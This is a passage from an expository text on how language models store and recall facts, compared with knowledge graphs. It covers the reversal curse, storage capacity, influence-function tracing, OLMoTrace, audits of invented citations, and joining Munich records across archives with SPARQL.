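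A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, trained one copy of a LLaMA model further on facts it could already state and another on facts it couldn't. On a set of questions about entities, the first copy then scored 40 per cent and the second 28. With better prompts, such as ones with worked examples, they scored 43 and 42. Most of the second copy's apparent loss was a failure to recall facts that were still in its weights.

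### Facts that run one way

A triple can be read from either end. To find the city that Dominik Krause governs, a user moves the question mark to the other side:

`SELECT ?city WHERE { ?city wdt:P6 wd:Q123754669 }`

A knowledge graph needs no extra statement to answer a question in the reverse direction, but a language model may. If its training texts give a fact only in the order "A is B", it often can't produce A when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. "A is B" is shorthand for a relation between A and B. A fair test uses the proper inverse of that relation, such as "is governed by" for "governs", because swapping the names around "is" can produce a different claim or a false one (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026).

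The mechanism of recall may explain why this happens. According to *DiffER* (2026), a key in the feed-forward memories calls up its value, but the value doesn't call up the key. Training has the same bias, since it rewards the model for predicting later words from earlier ones. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated word order from meaning by training models on data from a knowledge graph. The models' failures came from word order, not from trouble with the idea of an inverse relation, and training on both orders largely removed them.

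Other remedies work in part. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a model with one billion weights and raised its success on reversed questions from almost nothing to 50 per cent. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-word training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. Models trained the ordinary way scored near zero on reversed questions. On invented facts about celebrities, a BERT model trained with hidden words scored 86.4 per cent, and a version of Google's Gemma trained with a similar method scored 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

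Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the vectors for the forward and reverse versions of a fact in the models that had succeeded. If the training had produced one fact that works both ways, the two vectors should lie close together or differ in some regular way. Neither pattern appeared. The two versions looked like separate entries, so the training may work by storing the fact twice, although the test would have missed a more complicated connection.

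Some evidence suggests that the model stores the reverse fact but has trouble recalling it. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) cites work in which models that failed an open question picked the right answer from a list. The problem hardly arises for the mayor of Munich, because journalists write both "Munich's mayor, Dominik Krause" and "Dominik Krause, the mayor of Munich". It matters more for obscure facts that only a few texts state, all in the same order. He et al. saw the problem even in models trained directly on Wikidata's triples, which had more trouble with inverse relations than with combining two relations into a new one.

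### How many facts fit

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits per weight, but they don't all count the same thing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on generated biographies of invented people, then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to encode the facts the models could reproduce. The models held 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures.

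Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They used random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the model retained had to be memorization. They measured how much shorter a description of the strings becomes for someone who has the model. This counts a saving of a few bits on a string even if the model can't recite it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that the model can recall when asked. Their figure of 2 bits per weight is therefore more relevant for facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a compression measure to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, and measured up to 2.00 bits per weight, which it treats as lower bounds.

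Take the founding year of an institution as an example. If it lies somewhere between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and picking one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. A model with eight billion weights could then hold at most

8 billion × 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8 billion founding years

That is more than the billion or so facts of every kind in Wikidata. The figure shrinks quickly under less ideal conditions:

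| Conditions | Bits per weight | Founding years in 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.2 billion |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 0.9 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times, amid seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 44 million |

Even the lower rows overestimate what a model can store. The calculation assumes that every weight stores founding years, leaving none for grammar, reasoning or anything else. It also counts only the year, although the model must store which institution the year belongs to. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, recording which of 160 million possible names occur in a set of one million people takes at least seven more bits per person. Developers also often compress finished models to save memory. In these experiments, rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce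 capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

The experiment by He and colleagues shows how far a model can fall short of its storage capacity. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA-2-13b could hold more than 500 bits per triple, yet it got a substantial share of the 46 million triples wrong. What the model had learned before already took up some of that capacity. But the models did worse on rare entities and relations than on common ones, which suggests that too little repetition limited them more than lack of space.

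Companies rarely disclose how many weights their closed models have, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the number from how many obscure facts the models can recall. The test has 1,400 questions on seven levels of obscurity, including founding years from Wikidata and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li first gave it to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. The line fitted to these results gives an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

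The fit probably looks somewhat better than it should, because Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favours questions that larger models are more likely to get right. Refusals also distort the estimates. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion weights, far below those for its predecessors, which Li attributes to the model declining to answer more often.

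A more reliable result is that, among open models of the same size, newer ones scored no better on these questions than older ones, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month. Better training has made models of a given size reason better without making them store noticeably more facts. The models still gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of questions about founding years, compared with under 1 per cent of questions about capitals, perhaps because any four-digit number looks plausible.

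### Reading facts without asking

If facts correspond to directions, it might be possible to read them out of a model without prompting it with questions. The most promising method uses the vectors that the model produces for a name. For many relations, one fixed linear map takes the subject's vector close to the vector for the right object. The map for a person's language, for example, should take one person's vector close to the vector for French and another's close to the vector for Italian.

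A small pilot in 2026 tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experimenters learned a map for each of six relations from 2,000 knowledge-graph pairs and applied it to 250 new subjects. For native language, the right answer was among the ten nearest of 16,648 candidates in 89.6 per cent of cases, and never without the map. For capitals, the map reached 24.4 per cent, but taking the candidates nearest to the subject gave 22.4 per cent. The method recovered broad attributes such as languages and continents much better than individual cities.

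As a safeguard, the experimenters then accepted a decoded fact only if at least two independent chains of other statements in the graph also linked the subject to the answer. For native language, 55 facts passed and all were correct. They later ran the same test guessing "French" for everybody. That guess passed 63 times and was correct in 88.9 per cent of those cases. Most of the perfect score therefore reflected how common French was among the subjects. Petroni and colleagues had included the same kind of control in their test of BERT.

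After the experimenters excluded the common answers, a sweep of 62,000 subjects still produced 696 facts, compared with 32 when they deliberately used the wrong subject's vector. They could check 107 of a sample of 400 against outside sources, and 90.7 per cent of those were correct. The signal is real but small, and it comes from a single small model.

Reading the weights without running the model was less successful. In the pilot, searching individual neurons for programming idioms worked about as well as searching the same number of random directions, some 396,000. Both searches seemed to find all or nearly all of the 13 idioms. The linear maps worked only with a list of candidates from the graph, and translating their output directly into words succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time. Such methods can help people check facts they already have in mind, but people still have to prompt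 a model to discover what else it holds.

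## Tracing a model's answer back to its sources

Ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which weight, so finding the weights behind an answer would not reveal which texts shaped them. Anyone who wants a source has to look for it separately, and can ask which documents caused the answer, which support it, and which one the model cites when a user asks for a source.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Dominik Krause is the mayor of Munich. Thousands of news items in its training data, including some that mention him only in passing, may have made the model likely to give his name. The city's organisational chart of July 2026 supports the answer even if the chart was never in the training data. When the user asks for a source, the model may name a newspaper article that sounds plausible but doesn't exist. The same document could influence the answer, support it and be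 cited for it, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

### Documents that caused the answer

A document caused an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the answers, but that takes a full training run for each document. Influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

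Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over all documents. The loss of a text is low when the model gives that text a high probability. If training gave one document z a little extra importance, ε, the weights would settle in a slightly different place:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the document's loss changes as that weight changes. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A single document can't move the weights far in a direction where the loss curves sharply, because that would raise the average loss too much. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore reduces the document's estimated effect in those directions.

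The shift in the weights also changes the loss of the answer q. Researchers usually flip the sign, so that documents that make the answer more probable get positive scores:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In a toy model with two weights, the answer has the gradient (2, 1), document A has (3, 0) and document B has (0, 3). Multiplying each document's numbers by the answer's matching numbers and adding the products gives A a score of 6 and B 3. But if the loss curves six times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, H⁻¹ divides the first product by six. A then scores 1 and B still scores 3, so the ranking reverses.

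For a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three approximations. GradSim ignores the curvature and compares the gradients directly. K-FAC builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients of many examples.

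The gradients also need compressing, because each is as long as the list of weights. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a method called LoRIF has extended this kind of tracing to models with 70 billion weights by storing 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 that an ordinary compressed gradient needs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses one-bit compression and tests it on models with up to 32 billion weights, but only for the data used in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining on the main body of text.

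Even an exact calculation would assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It would also measure the effect of deleting only one document at a time. If 10,000 articles name the mayor of Munich, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they produced the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of deleting one document depends heavily on random differences between training runs.

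*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) brought influence functions to large language models, covering models with up to 52 billion weights. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues examined two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled five million documents and processed 80 questions together. For factual questions, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger.

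These rates probably understate how much the models rely on documents that contain the answer, because the documents that mattered may have been outside the sample and Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For mathematical questions, the top documents almost never contained the answer but often demonstrated the method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope.

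In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided sampling by training their own eight-billion-weight model on 365 million web passages. Their index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5 per cent of about 5,400 facts, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the fact. An ordinary keyword search, which does not use the model, found such a passage among its top ten results for 84.5 per cent.

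They then gave the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Passages selected by TrackStar raised the probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, and passages from the keyword search raised it by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. The passages that state a fact most clearly are often not the ones that most increase the model's probability of giving the right answer.

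In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly answered "Germany" when prompted for the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, but the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. They suggest that the model learned very common facts, such as which country Munich is in, early in training, so the gradients at the end of training hardly reflect them. In another example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The top-ranked passage was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

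Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the sentences from which a model learned a fact. To identify those sentences, they trained small models with and without the likely candidates. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and many that mentioned only one. A model trained on the full Wikipedia text learned roughly 660 well-covered facts. The model trained without the removed sentences failed to learn 261 of them. It still got the rest right, perhaps because the filter missed some mentions or because related text made the answers easy to guess.

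Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact that did depend on the removed sentences, only 19 per cent named both entities in the fact, and 66 per cent named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These models were far smaller than current ones, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch may be smaller today.

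Part of the mismatch also comes from the method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model with four billion weights invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value. A common method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. This is a serious problem for real training data, which repeats any well-known fact many times.

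Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score individual tokens. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. If a model already gives "Krause" a probability of 99 per cent at the relevant point in an article, this factor shrinks that token's contribution to a hundredth. Averaging over the whole article then dilutes that contribution with the scores of irrelevant words. When they removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the recovery rate for correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

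On a different benchmark, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 8 per cent with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40 per cent with the corrected loss, so the new ranking was much better at finding the documents its accuracy depended on. Both experiments used fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown gains of this size on the full pretraining data of a large model.

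### Documents that support the answer

A search engine can find a document that supports a model's answer without examining the model. Finding support in the model's own training data is harder because it requires access to that data, which most developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace searches that data for passages that match a model's answer word for word.

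Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the procedure:

1. From each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the training data. It discards runs that cross sentence boundaries or lie inside longer ones.
2. It estimates how rare each run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the rarest, about five for every 100 tokens of the answer.
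3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining run.
4. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how well their keywords fit the user's prompt and the whole answer.

The training data for the largest OLMo 2 model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to scan for each answer. The institute therefore built an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

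In one demonstration, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the phrase in the training data and linked to the original web page, so a user could judge whether the page was reliable. The tool also matched supposedly creative writing in the style of Tolkien to a piece of fan fiction.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that this document produced them, since the model may have learned the same fact from other texts that word it differently. The document may also not support the claim. The words "the mayor of Munich, Dominik Krause" could come from a satirical article or from a sentence that goes on to deny the claim. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes, supporting evidence or citations. A user who reads a document and finds that it states the fact can cite it on that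 basis.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases. The sentence "Krause has governed the Bavarian capital since May" supports the answer about the mayor but may share no useful phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. When someone renames a program's variables, OLMoTrace finds only short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranks first.

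*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) introduces SimpleTrace, a newer tool that follows the same approach but can ignore sentence boundaries, which would otherwise split up code and lists. It can also search for the whole answer as a single match. The paper also points out that when OLMoTrace merges two overlapping runs in its last step, it can highlight a longer passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data.

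### Documents the model names

Users of closed models can't run these searches on the training data, but they can ask the model for a source. Without a web search or a supplied document, the model generates the reference the same way as the rest of its answer, one probable token at a time, so the author, journal and title can each be plausible even if no such article exists.

Several audits have looked up the references that models produce from their weights alone. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 40 areas of computer science, and Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers four fields from structural engineering to biomedicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests citations of Thai law.

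| Audit | Models | What it checked | Share invented, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 13 | 375,000 references | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | 10 | 69,557 references | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | 24,518 responses | 10.2% to 98.4% |
| *NitiBench+* | 33 | Statute sections cited in 500 court cases | 0% to 53.0% |

The ranges are wide partly because the audits include small and old models. Topaz and colleagues found that 55.4 per cent of all responses contained an invented reference, compared with 35.3 per cent for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 per cent, but it gave no reference in about half its responses. Of the responses that did include one, 21.3 per cent contained an invented reference.

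References to real papers often contained other errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied a real paper with a working identifier about 77 per cent of the time. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7 per cent, because models tended to get the first author right and make up the others. No model got every checked detail right in more than 54.6 per cent of its responses. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so a reference with every checked detail correct might still not support the passage citing it.

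The Thai results look much better for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of law without looking anything up, and every one existed. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Some of the improvement may come from better models, but section numbers are also easier to guess than article titles. Legal codes number their sections in sequence, so even a careless guess within the right range will usually hit a section that exists, while a made-up title will almost never match a real article.

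The models also often cited sections that exist but differ from the ones the court relied on. *NitiBench+* scores the overlap from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and extra sections. The large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when working from their weights alone. Some of the extra sections may have been relevant law, but a reader can't assume that a citation is right just because the section exists.

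Repeating a request is a quick first check on whether a reference is real. In *GhostCite*, all 13 models repeated real references more consistently than invented ones. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for consistency on real references and 0.04 on invented ones. Naser found that when at least three models named the same work, it existed in 95.6 per cent of cases. Every model did worse on recent work than on classic work, which is likely to be mentioned in more of the training texts. Agreement can only suggest that a work exists, and someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

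Invented references have already appeared in published papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, which found such references in 295 of them. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025.

### Training a model to cite

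Most systems that cite sources retrieve documents first and refer to those. Training can instead teach the model which document each fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which every training document had an identifier. The model first learned the documents together with their identifiers, then practised answering questions and citing the matching identifier. The practice questions covered only some of the documents, so the researchers could test whether the model had learned to cite the others.

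That experiment used uniform, synthetic biographies. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and on fictional documents written after the model's training. They used document titles as identifiers. Simply putting the title at the end of each document helped little, so they generated two kinds of extra training text. One kind paired a document's title with a question about its contents. The other contained an answer drawn from several documents, with the source of each part named.

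The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation was correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, it was correct if the model named the exact document the question came from.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, practice in citing only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
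| Same, plus documents with titles at the end | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Same, plus both kinds of extra text | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The extra texts improved the citations considerably, but about 70 per cent were still wrong. The software let the Qwen models choose only from real titles, so they could not invent one. GPT-4.1 was not restricted this way and had not been trained on these titles as identifiers, so its scores are not directly comparable. Wikipedia was the easiest source to cite without special training, probably because an article's title is often just the name of its subject.

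Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model was guessing titles that resembled the answer. About 40 per cent of citations were still correct for the fictional documents whose titles gave the least help, so the model had learned some real links between facts and documents. Repetition alone did not produce these links. Showing the model the same documents and titles more often raised its success at naming the title of a complete document from 27.0 to 74.6 per cent, but its success at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8 to 6.0 per cent.

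A citation of this kind also comes from the model's weights. The model has learned one association between Munich and its mayor and another between that fact and a title, and either can be wrong. Even a correct title doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. But it gives the reader a real document to check, without the system having to fetch documents for each question. Huang and colleagues estimate that a standard retrieval system feeds the model about 130 times as much text per question.

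The training takes a lot of compute because the extra texts added seven times as many tokens as the 390 million in the original documents. OLMo 2's training data is more than 10,000 times larger than those documents, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale. Citation quality was still improving at the largest amount of extra text tested, 16 times the original.

### What a reader can cite

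Developers could help by disclosing what they trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training", a duty that Huang and colleagues mention as one motive for their work. The Act's preamble suggests listing the main data collections and describing other sources in general terms. Such a summary might show that the training data included Wikipedia and German news sites, but not which article the mayor's name came from. If the summary names a publicly available dataset, though, outsiders can search it for supporting text.

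When a model is the only source for a claim, a reader can cite the answer as something a particular model produced on a particular day. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, class a model's confident output as a judgment and consider it an error to record it as an observed fact. They want each stored piece of knowledge to carry its provenance, the conditions under which it holds and its status, including whether someone observed or inferred it, but a model's answer alone includes none of these.

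The major citation guides treat a model's answer much like the output of software. The American Psychological Association's 2023 guidance lists the company as the author, along with the model's name and version. It suggests putting long answers in an appendix, because readers may not be able to retrieve the conversation. The Modern Language Association uses a description of the prompt in place of a title, followed by the tool, version, company and date. It advises against naming the tool as an author and tells writers to check any sources the tool supplies. Chicago style generally cites the answer in the text or a note, and includes it in the bibliography only if readers can open the conversation through a public link.

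These formats identify the answer but do not make it more reliable. The version and the exact prompt matter most, because the same question can produce "Reiter" from one model and "Krause" from another. Others can rerun the prompt if the weights are public, but a closed model's company may withdraw the version, leaving the saved text as the only evidence. A writer who needs the name of Munich's mayor should cite the city's dated organisational chart, and cite the model only when writing about the model's answer.

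## Identifying things and joining sources

Munich's dated organisational chart is enough to establish who governs the city, but many questions need facts from several sources whose publishers have never coordinated. Before combining these facts, a reader has to know that the sources describe the same thing. Publishers of knowledge graphs make this possible by using the same identifiers or by linking their identifiers to someone else's. A language model learns from all its sources together and has only names to identify the things they describe.

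### Joining records of Munich

Three archives hold records of the city. *amp index places* lists the places in an Austrian digital edition of papers connected with the poet W. H. Auden. The Gateway to Oklahoma History's *Germany* (2022) is a place record from an American archive, and *München* comes from another Austrian database. The city's name differs between the records, but their identifiers overlap. These come from Wikidata, the place database GeoNames and the GND, a shared file of names that German-speaking libraries maintain.

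| Record | Name of the city | GeoNames | Wikidata | GND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *amp index places* | Munich | 2867714 | Q1726 | 4127793-4 |
| The Gateway to Oklahoma History | Germany - Bavaria - Munich, Urban District - Munich | 2867714 | Q1726 | – |
| *München* | München | 2867714 | – | 4127793-4 |

The *München* record lists institutions in the city, including the Ukrainian Free University, but no mayor. Wikidata has the mayor, but the record doesn't give Wikidata's number for Munich. The Auden index has both the GeoNames and the Wikidata number, so it can connect the two. Suppose a user has converted the two Austrian records into triples, put each in its own named graph and written the GeoNames numbers as full URIs, since the index gives only the bare number. With made-up names for the graphs and their properties, the query could look like this:

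```
SELECT ?institution ?mayor WHERE {
  GRAPH :muenchen {
    ?place :geonames ?number .
    ?place :locationOf ?institution .
  }
  GRAPH :auden {
    ?entry :geonames ?number .
    ?entry :wikidata ?city .
  }
  SERVICE :wikidataEndpoint {
    ?city wdt:P6 ?mayor .
  }
}
```

`GRAPH` restricts a block to the triples from one source. `SERVICE` sends a block to another endpoint, a web address that accepts SPARQL queries. The variable `?number` joins the first two blocks because it must have the same value in both, and `?city` joins the second and third in the same way. The query returns one row per institution, with Krause listed beside each.

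The sources stay separate. If the university turns out to be somewhere else, the user knows that the error is in the *München* record. The answer depends on all three sources, so its provenance is M × A × W, where A is the Auden index. That index contributes only the claim that two numbers refer to the same city, but the answer fails if that claim is wrong.

Agreement between joined sources can also mislead. All three archives place Munich at exactly 48.13743° north and 11.57549° east, most likely because they copied the coordinates from GeoNames.

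The method works on a much larger scale. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, contains about 40 billion triples in graph form, and the query engine QLever can search it together with Wikidata, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki. *Template-Based Question Answering over Linked Geospatial Data* (2020) linked OpenStreetMap to DBpedia and to a database of administrative boundaries. One of its questions is which Greek politicians graduated from a university on an island in the region of Western Greece, and answering it requires all three datasets.

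### Wrong links and dead links

The standard way to state that two URIs name the same thing is to link them with `owl:sameAs`. Anything stated about one then applies to the other. If an editor links the city of Munich to *Munich*, Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, the data then imply that the film has a mayor and the city has a director. Such errors spread because a chain of these links also counts as a link. Suppose five databases have correctly linked their URIs for the city, and five others have done the same for the film. A single wrong link between the two groups then equates every city URI with every film URI, creating 25 false identities.

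Most wrong links are less obvious than this one. A municipality, a built-up area and an island can share a name, and OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Wikidata* warns that the map may treat them as separate objects while Wikidata has one item for all three. GeoNames classes its Munich as a populated place, but a mayor governs a municipality. This mismatch doesn't affect a query about the mayor, but it could affect one about area or population.

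Identifiers also change. When Wikidata's editors find two items for the same thing, they merge them and turn one into a redirect, and some queries ignore links to a redirect. In OpenStreetMap, a mapper may delete a point and redraw the building as an outline, which has a new number. A query in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *QLever/Example queries* finds points on the map that link to a Wikidata item that doesn't link back. Sometimes an editor only needs to add the missing link, but in other cases the item no longer exists or has come to mean something else. A change in meaning is the hardest to notice because the link still works.

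A correct identifier is of little use if the database behind it doesn't respond. In *Eat your own KR*, Maillot, Faron and colleagues (2025) collected the addresses of 870 public SPARQL endpoints and found that only about 300 were available at any one time. More than 60 per cent of endpoints supported most of the current SPARQL standard, but `SERVICE`, the feature that joins one endpoint to another, had the least support. Software also differs in how it runs the same query. When they requested two random numbers in one query, 49 per cent of 317 endpoints returned the same number twice, contrary to the standard.

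*Wikidata Bibliographic Identifiers*, a 2026 inventory, reports an attempt to retrieve the data behind each of the 315 identifiers from other databases and websites in Wikidata's item for Mark Twain. Twain, a famous and very well-documented author, was chosen as the best case among 1.76 million people and other names connected with books.

Only about half of the sites answered a request from a simple program. The others required something that behaves like a web browser, so a person could probably still read many of them, but a program that joins data would get nothing. More than a third of the sites offered only web pages without structured data, and extracting triples from those requires a separate program for each layout. Most sites also repeated facts that Wikidata already had. The national libraries were the main exception, because they list works by and about Twain.

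The 315 identifiers are much less useful for automatic joins than these results suggest, but they can still serve as a crosswalk. If two libraries both link to Wikidata's item for Twain, a user can match their records without retrieving anything from the other 313 sites.

### Different schemas and licences

Two datasets can refer to the same city, such as Munich, and still use different properties to describe it. The properties used to describe the datasets themselves also vary. Maillot and colleagues found three properties for the address where a user can get the data, each used at around 50 endpoints. For the date of creation, they wrote a rule that treats four properties as equivalent. Without such a rule, a query that uses one property misses the dates recorded under the other three.

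The rule holds only for datasets. The four properties may differ in meaning elsewhere, so someone has to decide case by case whether to treat them as equivalent. Publishing the equivalence as a triple works only if the endpoint also draws the inference. At least 83 per cent of the endpoints did not support even basic inferences, so their users must write the alternatives into each query.

Licences can block a join that works technically. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, editors should not copy the map's data into Wikidata, because Wikidata releases everything without conditions and so can't preserve the map's requirements on credit and sharing. Wikidata's licence seems to permit copying in the other direction, but OpenStreetMap generally doesn't accept the data. Many of Wikidata's coordinates came through Wikipedia from products such as Google Maps, whose terms conflict with OpenStreetMap's,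 and Wikidata can't waive the rights of those products' owners.

Editors may import a value if they can verify that its original source allows this, so a statement's reference helps them check the licence as well as the fact. Identifiers are exempt from the restriction. A map object can carry the identifier Q1726, which lets a user combine the two datasets in a query without either project storing the other's data. Anyone who publishes the combined result still has to check both licences.

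### What a model gains and loses by blending

A language model needs none of this preparation. Krause may appear in its training texts as the Oberbürgermeister, the Lord Mayor or the head of the city's government, and the model can learn that these terms refer to the same office without anyone mapping them to each other. It can also relate a news report to a university's website although neither links to the other. A model may correctly answer which universities are in the city that Krause governs without a shared schema, working endpoint or common identifier.

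However, a model's answer no longer has parts that belong to different sources. A user can remove the block for the Auden index from the query above and see what changes, but nobody can remove a source from a finished model in this way. The attribution methods from the previous section only estimate the effect of removing one. A publisher also can't work out which source's licence applies to which part of the answer.

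The other difficulty is that a language model has no identifier to attach to a name when it writes out a fact. It can still usually identify "Munich" as the film in a sentence about Spielberg, because the vector for the name depends on the surrounding words. An earlier version of GPTKB, the graph of a GPT model's knowledge, used the name itself as the identifier, so it has at least four entries for the city of Munich: "Munich" with 83 statements, "Munich, Germany" with 73, "Munich, Bavaria" with 48, and "City of Munich".

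All four entries give Dieter Reiter as mayor, but they don't use the same relation name for partner towns. "Munich" lists them under both "sisterCity" and "twinTown", while "Munich, Germany" uses "twinCity". Harare appears only in the "Munich" entry under "sisterCity", so a user has to choose the right one of four entries and the right one of three relations to find it.

### How GPTKB 2.0 tells things apart

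Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, dealt with this by giving each thing a number, a label, a description and a list of other names. In their GPTKB 2.0, E21335 is the city of Munich and E854833 is the film. They did not use Wikidata's identifiers, which would not have covered every entity, since 36.8 per cent of a sample of 1,000 had no Wikidata item.

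The process starts when GPT-5.1 writes out triples about a subject, and the object of a triple is a name such as "Munich". The program then has to decide whether the graph already contains the thing that the name refers to:

1. **Triple context.** The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar labels. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, receives the name, the triple it came from, and the labels and descriptions of the five. It chooses one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it chooses an entity, the program adds the name to that entity's list.
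2. **Generated description.** If the answer is "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description from the name and the triple. From "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich" it should describe a film, and from "Europe, has major city, Munich" a city.
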